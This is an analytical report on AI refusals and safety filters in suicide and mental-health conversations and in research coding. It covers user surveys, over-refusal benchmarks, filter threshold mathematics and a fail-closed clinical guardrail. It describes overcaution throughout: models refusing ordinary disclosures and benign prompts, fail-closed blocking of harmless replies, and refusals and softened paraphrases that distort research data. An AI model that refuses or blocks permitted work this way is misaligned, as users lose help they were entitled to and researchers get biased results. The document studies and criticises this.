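The design also repeats an old confusion by putting people who express suicidal thoughts in the same suicide category as people who ask about means. The template opens with a refusal for both. The woman grieving for her brother has not asked for anything that a chatbot needs to refuse, and even a gently worded refusal would imply that she had.

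### Whether refusing is the safe choice

A cautious company or hospital may still prefer that its tool refuse whenever suicide comes up. The argument is that a refusal withholds dangerous help, does no harm itself, and leaves the person free to seek help from someone better qualified. If all three claims are true, the worst outcome of a refusal is a missed chance to help.

Refusing a request for instructions does withhold dangerous help, provided that the refusal works. The o3 example and Copilot's links show two ways it may not. A safe completion should withhold the same instructions, so this argument for refusal justifies withholding methods but not ending the conversation. It hardly applies to a disclosure, because the person has not asked for dangerous help.

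It is harder to establish whether refusals themselves do harm. The most direct evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who in August 2025 surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who had used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, including therapists, psychiatrists and peer support workers. They rated real cases of refusal on a seven-point scale from "extremely harmful" to "extremely helpful", with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 4.07 among professionals and 3.64 among users. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term effects (3.49).

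These ratings are weak evidence that refusals do harm on average. They are close to neutral, and the researchers took most of the cases from news stories and Reddit, where people mainly report bad experiences. The clinicians' more favourable view is also uncertain, because with so few people and such widely spread ratings, a gap of 0.43 could easily be due to chance.

The survey shows that people's views varied widely, and interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals suggest why. One user had come to regard ChatGPT as a friend and felt anger and loss when it would not continue. Another was chatting about how alcohol affects him as he gets older when he was told to see a doctor. He felt infantilised and began to wonder what the system might do with what he had said. A user who described the shame of blunt refusals still preferred them to gentle ones because she could recognise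 them. She called the gentle ones "camouflage" and said they spoiled the voice she relied on for support.

Professionals worried most about people who already felt hopeless. One said such a person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and proposes a "compassionate completion standard" to prevent it. The term is useful, but nobody seems to have measured how often this harm occurs or how long it lasts. The interviews still make it plausible that some refusals hurt some people, so refusing cannot be assumed harmless.

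Several users said they would mind a refusal less if the chatbot blamed itself. One praised the companion app Replika for apologising that it was still learning how to talk about a subject. This avoids shaming the user, but it is misleading if the company has decided the chatbot should not discuss the subject. A plain statement of what the chatbot will not do, followed by what it can do, would be truthful and kind enough.

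### What happens to help-seeking

Whether people will seek help elsewhere depends heavily on what help they can reach. The user who had been angry at ChatGPT later decided that it had been right to send him to professionals, but he also pointed out that he lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user avoids 988, the US crisis line, because she fears for her privacy and worries that a call could bring the police to her door. After ChatGPT refused her, a third user went to Gemini, a chatbot with different safeguards that OpenAI could not control.

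Tang and colleagues observe that many users had turned to language models because they distrusted professional care or could not get it, so a referral may send them back to the same care. The professionals still generally supported referrals. They knew that a bare hotline number could feel, in one therapist's words, like "the AI is hanging up on them", but they thought the risk of an unpredictable reply in a crisis was worse. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how to refer people. One professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use, since making a choice can restore some sense of control. Another suggested that the chatbot check later whom the person had contacted.

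The law may also affect how chatbots refer people. California's SB 243, approved in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard messages that are easy to defend in court but ignore the person's situation. A company can comply by including a hotline number and still write the rest of the reply well, but a regulator can check only the number.

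The research does not establish how often a referral leads to a call. Six interviews show that people's circumstances matter, but they cannot show how many people get help. Counting the hotline numbers in replies shows only what a chatbot offered. Researchers would have to follow people after the conversation ended to find out how many called.

### Whether the chatbot keeps talking

Research on clinical practice does not support another reason a developer might have for refusal, the fear that discussing suicide will put the idea into someone's head. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that asking about suicide does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. It also cites a meta-analysis of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly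 worked more consistently than those that avoided it. Those studies involved human clinicians, and a chatbot could still discuss suicide badly, but the findings remove one reason for avoiding the subject altogether.

Judd and colleagues then tested whether a model keeps such a conversation open. In July 2025, 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients in chats with OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model roughly as capable as GPT-4o mini. Over seven messages, each client revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, an earlier attempt or a psychiatric hospital stay. The therapists put each message in their own words and checked every reply for five features that clinicians would expect.

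Almost all of the 829 replies expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific service and only 14% invited the client to say more. Invitations also became rarer as the conversation went on. After a client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first exchange to 0.8% in the seventh. Meanwhile, the model became more likely to name the danger, so it seems to have detected the risk better.

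Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk, but their design cannot separate the effect of risk from that of conversation length. Every message added another risk factor, so risk increased with length, and they did not test long conversations about something harmless. The model may stop asking questions as any conversation gets longer. A client would notice the same change either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it. The exact rates also apply to only one model and five fictional clients, and only the therapist who wrote each message scored the reply.

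Failing to invite the client to say more is milder than a refusal, since the client can keep typing. It still matters for people who doubt that anyone wants to hear from them, and adding a closing question takes the developer almost no effort.

### Eight models with and without clinical guidance

The best remaining argument for refusal is that a model's answer may be worse than no answer. In October 2026, Goel and colleagues examined this by giving eight models public posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm from three data sets: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X. Each model answered the posts under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels describing its suicidal content, with guidance that clinicians had helped to write, and with both the labels and the guidance.

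GPT-5 nano judged every reply twice, without being told which model or condition had produced it. One judgement was whether the reply refused. Replies that only referred the person elsewhere or only offered sympathy that could fit any post counted as refusals. The other judgement checked for 29 faults, such as missing a sign of danger, giving a wrong resource, agreeing with a harmful belief or sounding too certain. Any reply with at least one fault counted as risky. The table shows the percentages for the Reddit posts.

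| Model | Refused: post alone | Refused: labels | Refused: guidance | Risky: post alone | Risky: labels | Risky: guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 | 18.6 | 10.7 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 55.5 | 71.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 3.0 |
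| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 63.9 | 62.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 49.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 2.2 |

Refusal was common only in two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Five of the eight models refused fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts, yet between 18% and 64% of their replies were risky. The usual fault was inattention, in which the model answered but missed or ignored signs of danger or distress. Reducing refusals would therefore fix very few of these five models' risky replies.

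Labels telling the models about the suicidal content did not reliably help on their own. On the Reddit posts, they made replies significantly riskier in four models and significantly safer in none. Results on the other data sets were mixed. On X, labels cut Qwen's share of risky replies from 15.7% to 3.7% but raised Gemma's from 24.3% to 67.4%, largely because Gemma began giving dubious resources and recommending emergency measures that the posts did not justify. A developer who improves a filter and passes its warnings to a chatbot could therefore make the replies worse, unless the chatbot is also told what to do with them.

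Guidance worked much better. On its own, it significantly reduced risk in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and data set, and it reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With labels added, risk fell significantly in all 24, to between 1.9% and 6.6%, and refusals fell to about 2% or less. Suppressing refusals directly made two models engage more, but often made their replies riskier.

The guidance sets out three levels of concern. At the crisis level, the model should state its concern plainly, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and helpline numbers, encourage contact with someone trusted, and ask whether the person is safe now. At the middle level, it should ask directly about suicidal thoughts and may add a simple coping exercise. At the lowest level, it should be kind and useful, and not bring up suicide without cause. Because the guidance fits into a model's instructions,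 a hospital that builds a chatbot on an API could adapt it without training a model.

The hospital should not expect this to make 95% of its replies safe. Many of the faults on the checklist are the opposite of something the guidance requires, so the scores partly measure how closely the models followed the guidance, as they did for *PsychoSafe*. Crisis replies also had to stay under about 150 words, which gave the models fewer chances to make mistakes. The models answered single social media posts and never had to continue a conversation. Most are much weaker than the models now in leading consumer apps.

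No suicidal person rated the guided replies either. Under the guidance, crisis-level replies must not include coping exercises or problem-solving, and should offer a "brief safety bridge to real human help". This resembles the referrals that some interviewed users found dismissive, although it also acknowledges the user's distress and ends with a question. A reply could pass all 29 checks and still lead the woman to close the chat, which neither the checklist nor the model applying it could detect.

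## Over-blocking, under-blocking and the choice of threshold

The best threshold for a filter depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on how common real danger is among the tool's users.

### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

Harmful messages usually score higher than acceptable ones, but the scores overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks more harmful messages but also more acceptable ones, and raising it has the opposite effect.

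*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. Each row below applies a different threshold to the same model and patients.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 39% |
| 20% | 93% | 20% |
| 50% | 76% | 10% |

Raising the threshold from 6% to 50% removes about three-quarters of the false alarms, but the model then misses 24% of the cancers instead of 2%.

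A better detector separates safe from unsafe messages more cleanly, so it can reduce both missed unsafe messages and false alarms. Farinhas and colleagues compared their MindGuard classifiers with general guard models on the psychologists' test conversations. With its threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 6.6% of the safe ones. The larger MindGuard classifier caught 95% and wrongly flagged only 5.4%. When set to catch 95%, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 8.8% and the largest gpt-oss-safeguard model 13.3%. The test set contained only about 42 unsafe messages, so the difference between catching 90% and 95% is about two messages. Sword Health built both the classifier and the test around its own definitions of risk, which probably favours MindGuard.

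A threshold can also stop working when a developer updates the model that the filter relies on. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a filter as damaged if an update at least doubles its false alarms or cuts them by half or more. A sharp fall in false alarms can mean that the filter has also started to miss more harmful content.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

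Suppose a message has probability *p* of being harmful. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. If the filter acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Acting is better when

*p* × C_M > (1 − *p*) × C_FA

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule, in which costs can include wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Only the ratio between the costs matters. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the filter should act when the probability that content is harmful is above 50%. If missing harmful content is 20 times as bad as blocking harmless content, it should act above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

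The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the messages with a score of 0.05 are harmful. Many classifiers rank messages well but give scores that are too high or too low. The people running them need to recalibrate the scores or test different thresholds to find the one whose errors do the least harm.

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe how Cerebral, a US online mental health provider, explicitly chose how to weigh false alarms against missed crises. The company wanted to find crisis messages among the thousands that patients sent each day. The researchers asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20. The system sent flagged messages to a crisis specialist,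 who decided what to do, rather than blocking them.

In October 2022 the system checked 102,471 patient messages, of which 0.55% were crises. Swaminathan and colleagues report a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 66%. Specialists typically reviewed a flagged message within 8 to 13 minutes of the patient sending it, whereas responses had previously taken over nine hours on average. The exact threshold is less certain. Swaminathan and colleagues give it as 0.01, well below the 0.048 that the formula suggests for calibrated scores, but they also report that half of the harmless messages scored above 0.019. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore have flagged at least half of the harmless messages, far more than the system did. This makes the study a better model of how to agree on the relative weight of missed crises and false alarms than of where to set the threshold.

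### How rarity changes the meaning of a flag

If 0.15% of a million conversations involve someone at risk, the same share as in OpenAI's 2025 estimate for weekly ChatGPT users, that is 1,500 conversations. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would correctly flag 1,425 of them and wrongly flag 9,985 of the other 998,500. The table repeats the calculation for groups in which risk is more common.

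| Share at risk | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 75 | 12.5% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 1,000 | 66% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 91% |

The middle row is close to what a mental health app might face. *Beyond Simulations* reports an audit of the chatbot Ash. The safety classifier and clinicians checking for missed cases together found signs of suicide or self-harm risk in about 3.5% of 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 1.9% of 10,000 from December. The rate at a clinic that treats people after suicide attempts could easily exceed 10%.

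The filter is equally accurate in all three rows, but a flag justifies different actions in each. Among the general public, the filter raises seven false alarms for every correct flag. Acting on the flags is better than ignoring them if a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is probably that much worse when the response is to show a helpline number, but not when it is to send the police to someone's home. In the clinic, more than nine flags in ten are correct, so a nurse could reasonably phone every flagged patient.

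A clinic should also worry more about the conversations its filter does not flag, because about one in 180 of them involves someone at risk, compared with one in 13,000 among the public.

These differences make it hard to use one setting for both the public and a clinic. Elkan shows how to adjust a probability when the underlying rate changes. By his method, a message with a 1% chance of indicating danger when it comes from the public has a 43% chance in a clinic where one conversation in ten involves someone at risk. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should ignore the message in the public app and act on it in the clinic, which a single threshold on the unadjusted score cannot do. The calculation assumes that the groups differ only in how common danger is. Patients probably also write differently, so a clinic should test the threshold on its own messages.

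### Measuring over-refusal with Health-ORSC-Bench

Models' own refusals involve a similar trade-off, although users cannot see or set a threshold for them. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested 32 models on 80,000 prompts that looked harmful but were meant to be safe. Models that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.878, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

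*OR-Bench* had few health prompts, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to build a health version, *Health-ORSC-Bench*. They collected 2,306 harmful health prompts from seven existing data sets and sorted them into seven categories, including self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation. The open model Kimi-K2 then rewrote them into 39,886 prompts meant to be harmless but close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Seven guard models, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, checked each prompt, and the researchers kept the 31,920 that at least four models labelled harmless.

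The benchmark has two measures. The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that a model refuses. The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for typical refusal phrases. The safe completion rate is meant to be the share of replies that acknowledge the risk and still give useful information, but Zhang and colleagues counted every reply that another model, Grok-4, rated as a safe partial or full answer, whether or not it mentioned a risk.

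They tested 30 models without any standing instructions. The table shows over-refusal for nine of them on the "Hard" set of about 1,000 prompts.

| Model | All hard prompts | Self-harm prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.1% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 77.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.5% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.1% | 36.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 47.6% | 42.3% |
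| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 39.4% |
| Meditron 7B | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-Max | 0.1% | 0% |

The GPT models refused harmful prompts most often, but they also refused many of the supposedly harmless ones. Four of the five models trained for medicine refused under 15% of the hard prompts, but were also among the least likely to refuse harmful requests. Qwen-Max refused almost none of the hard prompts and gave safe completions to about 70%, although it refused fewer harmful requests than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models refuse more, but the results in their table don't consistently support this. GPT-5 refused less than the smaller GPT-5 mini (74.2%), and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 refused less than an older Llama with 8 billion.

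These percentages do not show how often a model refuses ordinary health questions. The Hard set included only prompts that at least ten of the same 30 models had refused, so high rates were guaranteed. The self-harm column appears to be based on just 71 prompts. Developers have replaced most of the leading models since the tests.

The bigger problem is that nobody checked whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. Sixteen people reviewed a sample of 196 original prompts, but only to confirm their categories. Kimi-K2 had instructions to change the wording but keep the original intention, so some of the rewrites may still be harmful requests. Guard models can't be relied on to catch these, because several of them missed medical danger in the ExpGuard tests when technical language obscured it. Grok-4 classed some of the hard prompts as malicious when it rated the replies. One prompt that 15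 models refused seems to ask, in ornate language, for a way to make skin images support a false story about a mole. Refusing to help fabricate medical evidence is reasonable, but Zhang and colleagues discuss the prompt as an ambiguous request that cautious models turned down.

Other refusals were clearly mistakes. Twenty-one models refused a question about how a breathing specialist's claims might mislead the public about climate and breathing, but GPT-5 treated it as a question about rhetoric and answered it. The keyword search may also have counted some good replies as refusals. In the paper, GPT-5 scores high on both over-refusal and safe completion, which could happen if many of its replies declined one part of a request and helped with the rest. The benchmark is useful for comparing models' caution on the same prompts, but it cannot measure how much of that caution is misplaced.

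### A guardrail built on clinicians' rules

Designers must decide what a filter should do when it cannot determine whether someone is in danger. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (October 2026) measured the downsides of one approach. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised four checks that a chatbot's reply must pass before the user sees it.

| Check | What the reply must do | If it fails |
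|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | Include 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers, if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm | The system replaces the reply |
| Referral | Suggest a licensed professional if the user's distress or difficulty functioning is at least moderate | The system adds a line suggesting one |
| Medication | Avoid giving a dose or instructions for a medicine it names | The system replaces the reply |
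| Non-reinforcement | Avoid numerical targets and approval of the behaviour in conversations about self-harm or disordered eating | The system replaces the reply |

The system first establishes sixteen facts about the message and the reply, such as whether the user mentions lethal means and whether the reply names a medicine. Llama-3.3-70B supplies fifteen of them, and a simple text search for 988 and 911 supplies the other. Fixed rules then turn the facts into a decision. The researchers checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and confirmed that the rules always give exactly one result, but this does not guarantee that the facts are right.

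The system is fail-closed, so when the language model cannot determine a fact, the system assumes the more dangerous answer. For example, a question about how long grief usually lasts does not show how distressed the person is, so the system assumes severe distress and requires a referral. If the model also cannot tell whether the person is in acute distress, the system assumes a crisis and replaces any reply that lacks 988 or 911.

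The AI judge in the earlier comparison used the same language model and written rules as the rule-based system but decided in one step. It raised false crisis alarms on 23 of 81 acceptable replies (28.4%), compared with 39 (48.1%) for the rule-based system. Each system missed two of the 13 replies that needed a crisis number and lacked one. In a separate group of 50 conversations chosen because they seemed harmless, the rule-based system blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked four. The main advantage of the rule-based system is that every decision can be traced to particular facts.

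The researchers revised the system to reflect the clinicians' decisions, partly by narrowing the definition of acute distress. Measured against the clinicians' labels, the false alarm rate for crisis signals fell from 72.4% to 39.5%, while recall fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. On 500 prompts from *Health-ORSC-Bench*, with the same replies before and after, the share that the system blocked rose from 6.0% (30) to 16.0% (80), although the revision should have reduced blocking.

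Most of the rise came from the researchers' rewording of the questions to the language model. In 56 conversations, the new wording led the model to answer in an invalid format and leave acute distress undetermined. Under the fail-closed rule, the system treated all 56 as crises and blocked them. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, while applying the old rules to the new facts resulted in 74 blocks. The clinicians' new rules therefore accounted for a net six of the 50 extra blocks, and the new facts for the rest.

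The researchers also recalculated the results under two other ways of handling undetermined facts.

| Undetermined facts | Blocked | Referral line added | Unchanged | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume danger (fail-closed) | 80 | 364 | 56 | 0 |
| Assume no danger | 24 | 5 | 471 | 0 |
| Ask a person to review | 13 | not reported | not reported | 431 |

The fail-closed rule was originally the researchers' choice. They showed its drawbacks to the two clinicians in August 2026, and both agreed to keep it, although it would have stayed in place even if they had not answered. The researchers have no evidence on whether it catches crises that the other policies would miss. Some of the blocks may have been right, given the doubts about the benchmark's labels, but the extra blocks resulted from a formatting problem, which is no reason to think they were better judgements. With only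 56 of the 500 replies passing unchanged, the researchers say the system is not ready for deployment.

### Examining "when in doubt, block"

Designers usually defend fail-closed rules, which block content when the filter is uncertain, by arguing that a missed crisis may end in a death while a false alarm is a nuisance. This argument holds only if missing a crisis is much worse than a false alarm, blocking prevents the harm, false alarms do little damage, and whoever sets the threshold considers the harm to everyone affected.

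A missed crisis is much worse than a typical false alarm, but even if it is 20 times as bad, acting is justified only when the risk is above 4.8%, and many doubtful messages fall below that. If a filter has no information about a message from the general public, the best estimate of the risk is the underlying rate, 0.15% in the earlier example. Blocking at that level is justified only if a miss is more than 665 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone might defend such a ratio for a life-threatening mistake, but they should have to state it. A fail-closed rule leaves the ratio unstated because it treats a remote possibility like a near certainty.

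Whether blocking prevents the harm depends on what the person wanted. The simple threshold formula assumes that a correct block leaves no harm behind. Wynants and colleagues give a fuller version that includes the cost of acting correctly. If C_B is the harm that a person at risk still suffers after a correct block, the filter should act when

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M − C_B)

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20. If blocking prevents all the harm of a miss, the threshold is 4.8%. If it prevents half, the threshold rises to 9.1%. If blocking leaves the person almost as badly off as a miss would (C_B = 19), the threshold rises to 50%.

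Withholding instructions for suicide probably prevents much of the harm, but blocking a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts may prevent very little. A 10% probability of danger could therefore justify withholding instructions but not ending the conversation. A filter needs a different threshold for each action, low for showing a helpline number and much higher for ending the conversation.

False alarms do little harm mainly when a person checks them. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a model for judging the psychological safety of chatbots, compares its crisis flag to a smoke alarm and argues that a false positive leads only to "a second look". That fits Cerebral's system, where a specialist read each flagged message and the patient usually noticed nothing. If a chatbot with no reviewers blocks by mistake, the user gets no answer.

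Giving flagged items a second look also takes staff time. At five minutes each, the 9,985 false alarms in the earlier example would take more than 830 hours to review. The choice of detector can raise the workload by about half: in *aipsy-judge*, Claude flagged 16.2% of 3,000 items as crises, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) warns that thresholds based only on measures such as recall and precision stay the same when staffing changes. Once reviewers fall behind, each extra false alarm delays help for someone in real danger.

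False alarms can also cause the filter to miss later cases, because a patient who gets several needless warnings may stop mentioning suicide, leaving the filter nothing to detect.

The two errors also have different consequences for users and providers. When a filter blocks something by mistake, the user loses an answer or a conversation, and the provider may never find out. When it misses a crisis, the user or their family suffers most, but the provider may face a lawsuit and bad publicity. Farinhas and colleagues cite a 2025 press report in which a family alleged that OpenAI had relaxed ChatGPT's guardrails shortly before a teenager's suicide. Someone who received no answer to a question about medication would usually find it much harder to prove an injury, so a provider has reason to fear misses more than false alarms.

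The threshold can shift a long way when the provider weighs errors differently from users. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm for users but 200 times as bad for the provider, the provider will want to block messages when the estimated probability of harm is above 0.5%, instead of 4.8%. The provider would rather block messages that fall between those two figures, but users would, on balance, be better off having them answered. Liability does not always favour blocking, since a family could also blame a company for turning away someone in crisis. Companies also want to keep their customers, which can push them towards blocking too little. Neither liability nor the wish to keep customers reliably leads to the threshold that is best for users.

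Users should therefore have a say in how over-blocking is weighed against under-blocking. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more. Yet six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists set Cerebral's ratio, and two clinicians on the research team kept the fail-closed rule. Neither study seems to have asked patients, who might have chosen the same settings.

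When a message is ambiguous, a chatbot can also ask what the person means, rather than only block or allow it. If someone writes "I can't do this any more", asking whether they are thinking about suicide does little harm if they mean their job, and the answer may settle the doubt.

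## Filters in research on sensitive subjects

A filter can remove records from a study. Training can also lead a model to soften the wording of the records that remain, or to decline to rate them when it is used as an automated judge. Researchers may not notice, because the software still produces a tidy table of results.

### How refusals distort a percentage

Suppose a team has 200 interview transcripts, 80 of which mention violence, and asks a model to label each one. The model refuses to label 44% of the transcripts that mention violence and 5% of the others, and labels the rest correctly.

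| | Mention violence | Do not | Total | Share mentioning violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the model | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |
| Refused | 35 | 6 | 41 | 85% |
| Labelled | 45 | 114 | 159 | 28% |

The model made no labelling errors, yet the measured prevalence of violence was 28% when the true value was 40%. The usual 95% margin of error would run from about 21% to 35%, which excludes the true value. Interviewing more people would not correct the estimate. With 20,000 transcripts and the same refusal rates, the team would still get 28%, with a much narrower margin of error.

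If *p* is the true share of transcripts that mention violence, *r*₁ the refusal rate for those transcripts and *r*₀ the refusal rate for the others, then

measured share = *p*(1 − *r*₁) / [*p*(1 − *r*₁) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*₀)]

When the two refusal rates are equal, they cancel out and the measured share is *p*. If a model refused 44% of everything, the team would lose nearly half its data, but the measured prevalence would still be about 40%.

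Statisticians distinguish these cases by why the data are missing. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), a study of survey answers written by language models, found gaps scattered at random, which researchers can ignore. They can also correct for gaps that depend on something they have recorded, such as a participant's age. In the violence example, the gaps depend on what the team wants to measure, so the team cannot tell from the labelled transcripts alone how large the error is.

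Unlike a survey researcher whose participants never replied, the team still has the 41 refused transcripts and can read them. If nobody has time to do so, the team can at least report the range in which the true prevalence must lie. That range is wide, from 22.5% if none of the 41 mentions violence to 43% if all of them do.

### Interviews with survivors of firearm violence

In a University of Maryland study, *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used language models to code interviews with 21 Black men whom a trauma centre in the Washington, DC, area had treated for violent injuries. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered earlier trauma, community violence, retaliation and risky sexual activity. Three human coders had identified 41 codes and merged them into 11 broader ones.

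The researchers then ran 118 experiments with two small Llama models from 2024, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Most experiments divided the transcripts into short passages and asked the model to list the themes in each. On average, the models refused 44% of the prompts in an experiment, though the rate varied widely. Up to 65% of some men's accounts were lost.

Zhu and colleagues searched the refusals for keywords to identify the stated reasons. The most common was that the descriptions of violence were too graphic, even though the researchers had told the models that they wanted themes for research. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, which were central to the original study. Explicit language and African American English made refusal more likely, and one racial slur, which the men were not using as an insult, almost guaranteed refusal.

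The evidence on dialect is weaker than the evidence on graphic content. The researchers did not test the same passages reworded in standard English, so they could not separate the effect of how the men spoke from that of what they described. If dialect does raise refusal rates, it could create a false difference between groups. Suppose 40% of the transcripts in each of two groups mention violence, and the model refuses 25% of those transcripts in one group and 65% in the other. If it also refuses 5% of the other transcripts in both groups, the measured prevalence of violence would be 34% in the first group and 20% in the second.

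Refusal rates did not correlate with the study's quality scores, but this mostly reflects how the scores work. One score was the share of the 11 broad human codes that matched at least one machine code. The models produced about 3,000 different codes per experiment on average, and a theme counted if it appeared just once in 21 long interviews. A model could therefore lose half the passages about masculinity and still receive full marks for identifying the theme. A count of how many men raised the subject would be affected much more. The other score, the share of machine codes that matched any human code, does not measure missing passages.

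Some of the remaining output was also misleading. The smaller model produced a code about gang affiliation, but the supporting passages were mainly about injuries and fights. A reader who saw only the final themes would conclude that gangs were prominent in these men's lives, without knowing that the model had skipped much of what they said.

Larger or newer models may refuse far less, so the 44% is a poor forecast for a study starting now.

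### Three hospital notes and nine thousand voters

Filters can also remove very little. In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024) wanted to find emergency patients who had been in jail or prison, a history that hospitals seldom record in a searchable form. They sent 200 notes to GPT-4 through Azure, and the content filter blocked three. The researchers left those three out of their GPT-4 analysis rather than delete the offending words and try again, because those words might have been evidence of incarceration.

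GPT-4 identified every patient with a history of incarceration in the notes it processed. Judging from the paper's results for another model, about 112 of the 200 notes recorded such a history. If all three blocked notes recorded one and counted as misses, GPT-4's recall would fall from 100% to about 97%, so the filter could not have changed the main finding much. It might matter more in a study of sexual assault, where a larger share of the notes would contain language that Azure's filter blocks.

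A tool can fail to label data without openly refusing. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and other tools on guessing the race of North Carolina voters from their names, and compared the guesses with the race that 17,998 voters had reported. Haiku was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the best rate of any tool, but it labelled only half of the voters. It openly refused 21% of the names and answered "Unknown" for another 29%, so a researcher who counted only the refusals would have missed more than half of the unlabelled voters.

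Those gaps distorted the estimated age difference between White and Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older, but with Haiku's labels, the difference was about ten years. Haiku disproportionately answered "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were unusually young. Pipal and colleagues then filled the gaps with labels from a tool that covered everyone, which removed the error due to missing voters but not the error due to wrong labels.

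Haiku's accuracy also looks less impressive because it skipped some cases. An older tool called pyethnicity, which labels everyone, was right 90.0% of the time on the same voters. When the researchers kept only the half of its labels with the highest confidence, its accuracy rose to 94.1%. Any tool can raise its score by skipping hard cases, but in research on abuse or suicide, those are often the cases the study is about.

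### Softened wording

A model can also process all the records and still change their content. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences containing slurs, insults and slang, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, without telling it to tone anything down. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, about one in 300.

Ten linguists then graded a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which was which. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo, and 51.6% became informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 58.9% became informal or formal. Polite sentences mostly stayed polite, so the changes were largely toward politer language.

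The study did not compare the model with people, who might well also choose a milder word when asked to paraphrase a slur. Some of the softening may therefore come from the task rather than the model's safety training. Either way, researchers can lose evidence. If an interviewee repeats the racist abuse her attacker shouted and the model writes only that he "insulted her", the summary omits the evidence of a racist motive. A log of refusals would not show this omission, because the model did not refuse.

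Asking the model to keep the original meaning may not prevent this. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning, but the models still shifted the opinions in the posts. Google's Gemma 3, for example, pushed posts in favour of feminism and against atheism. These shifts are not filtering, but they show that the output needs to be checked against the original even when the model is told to preserve meaning.

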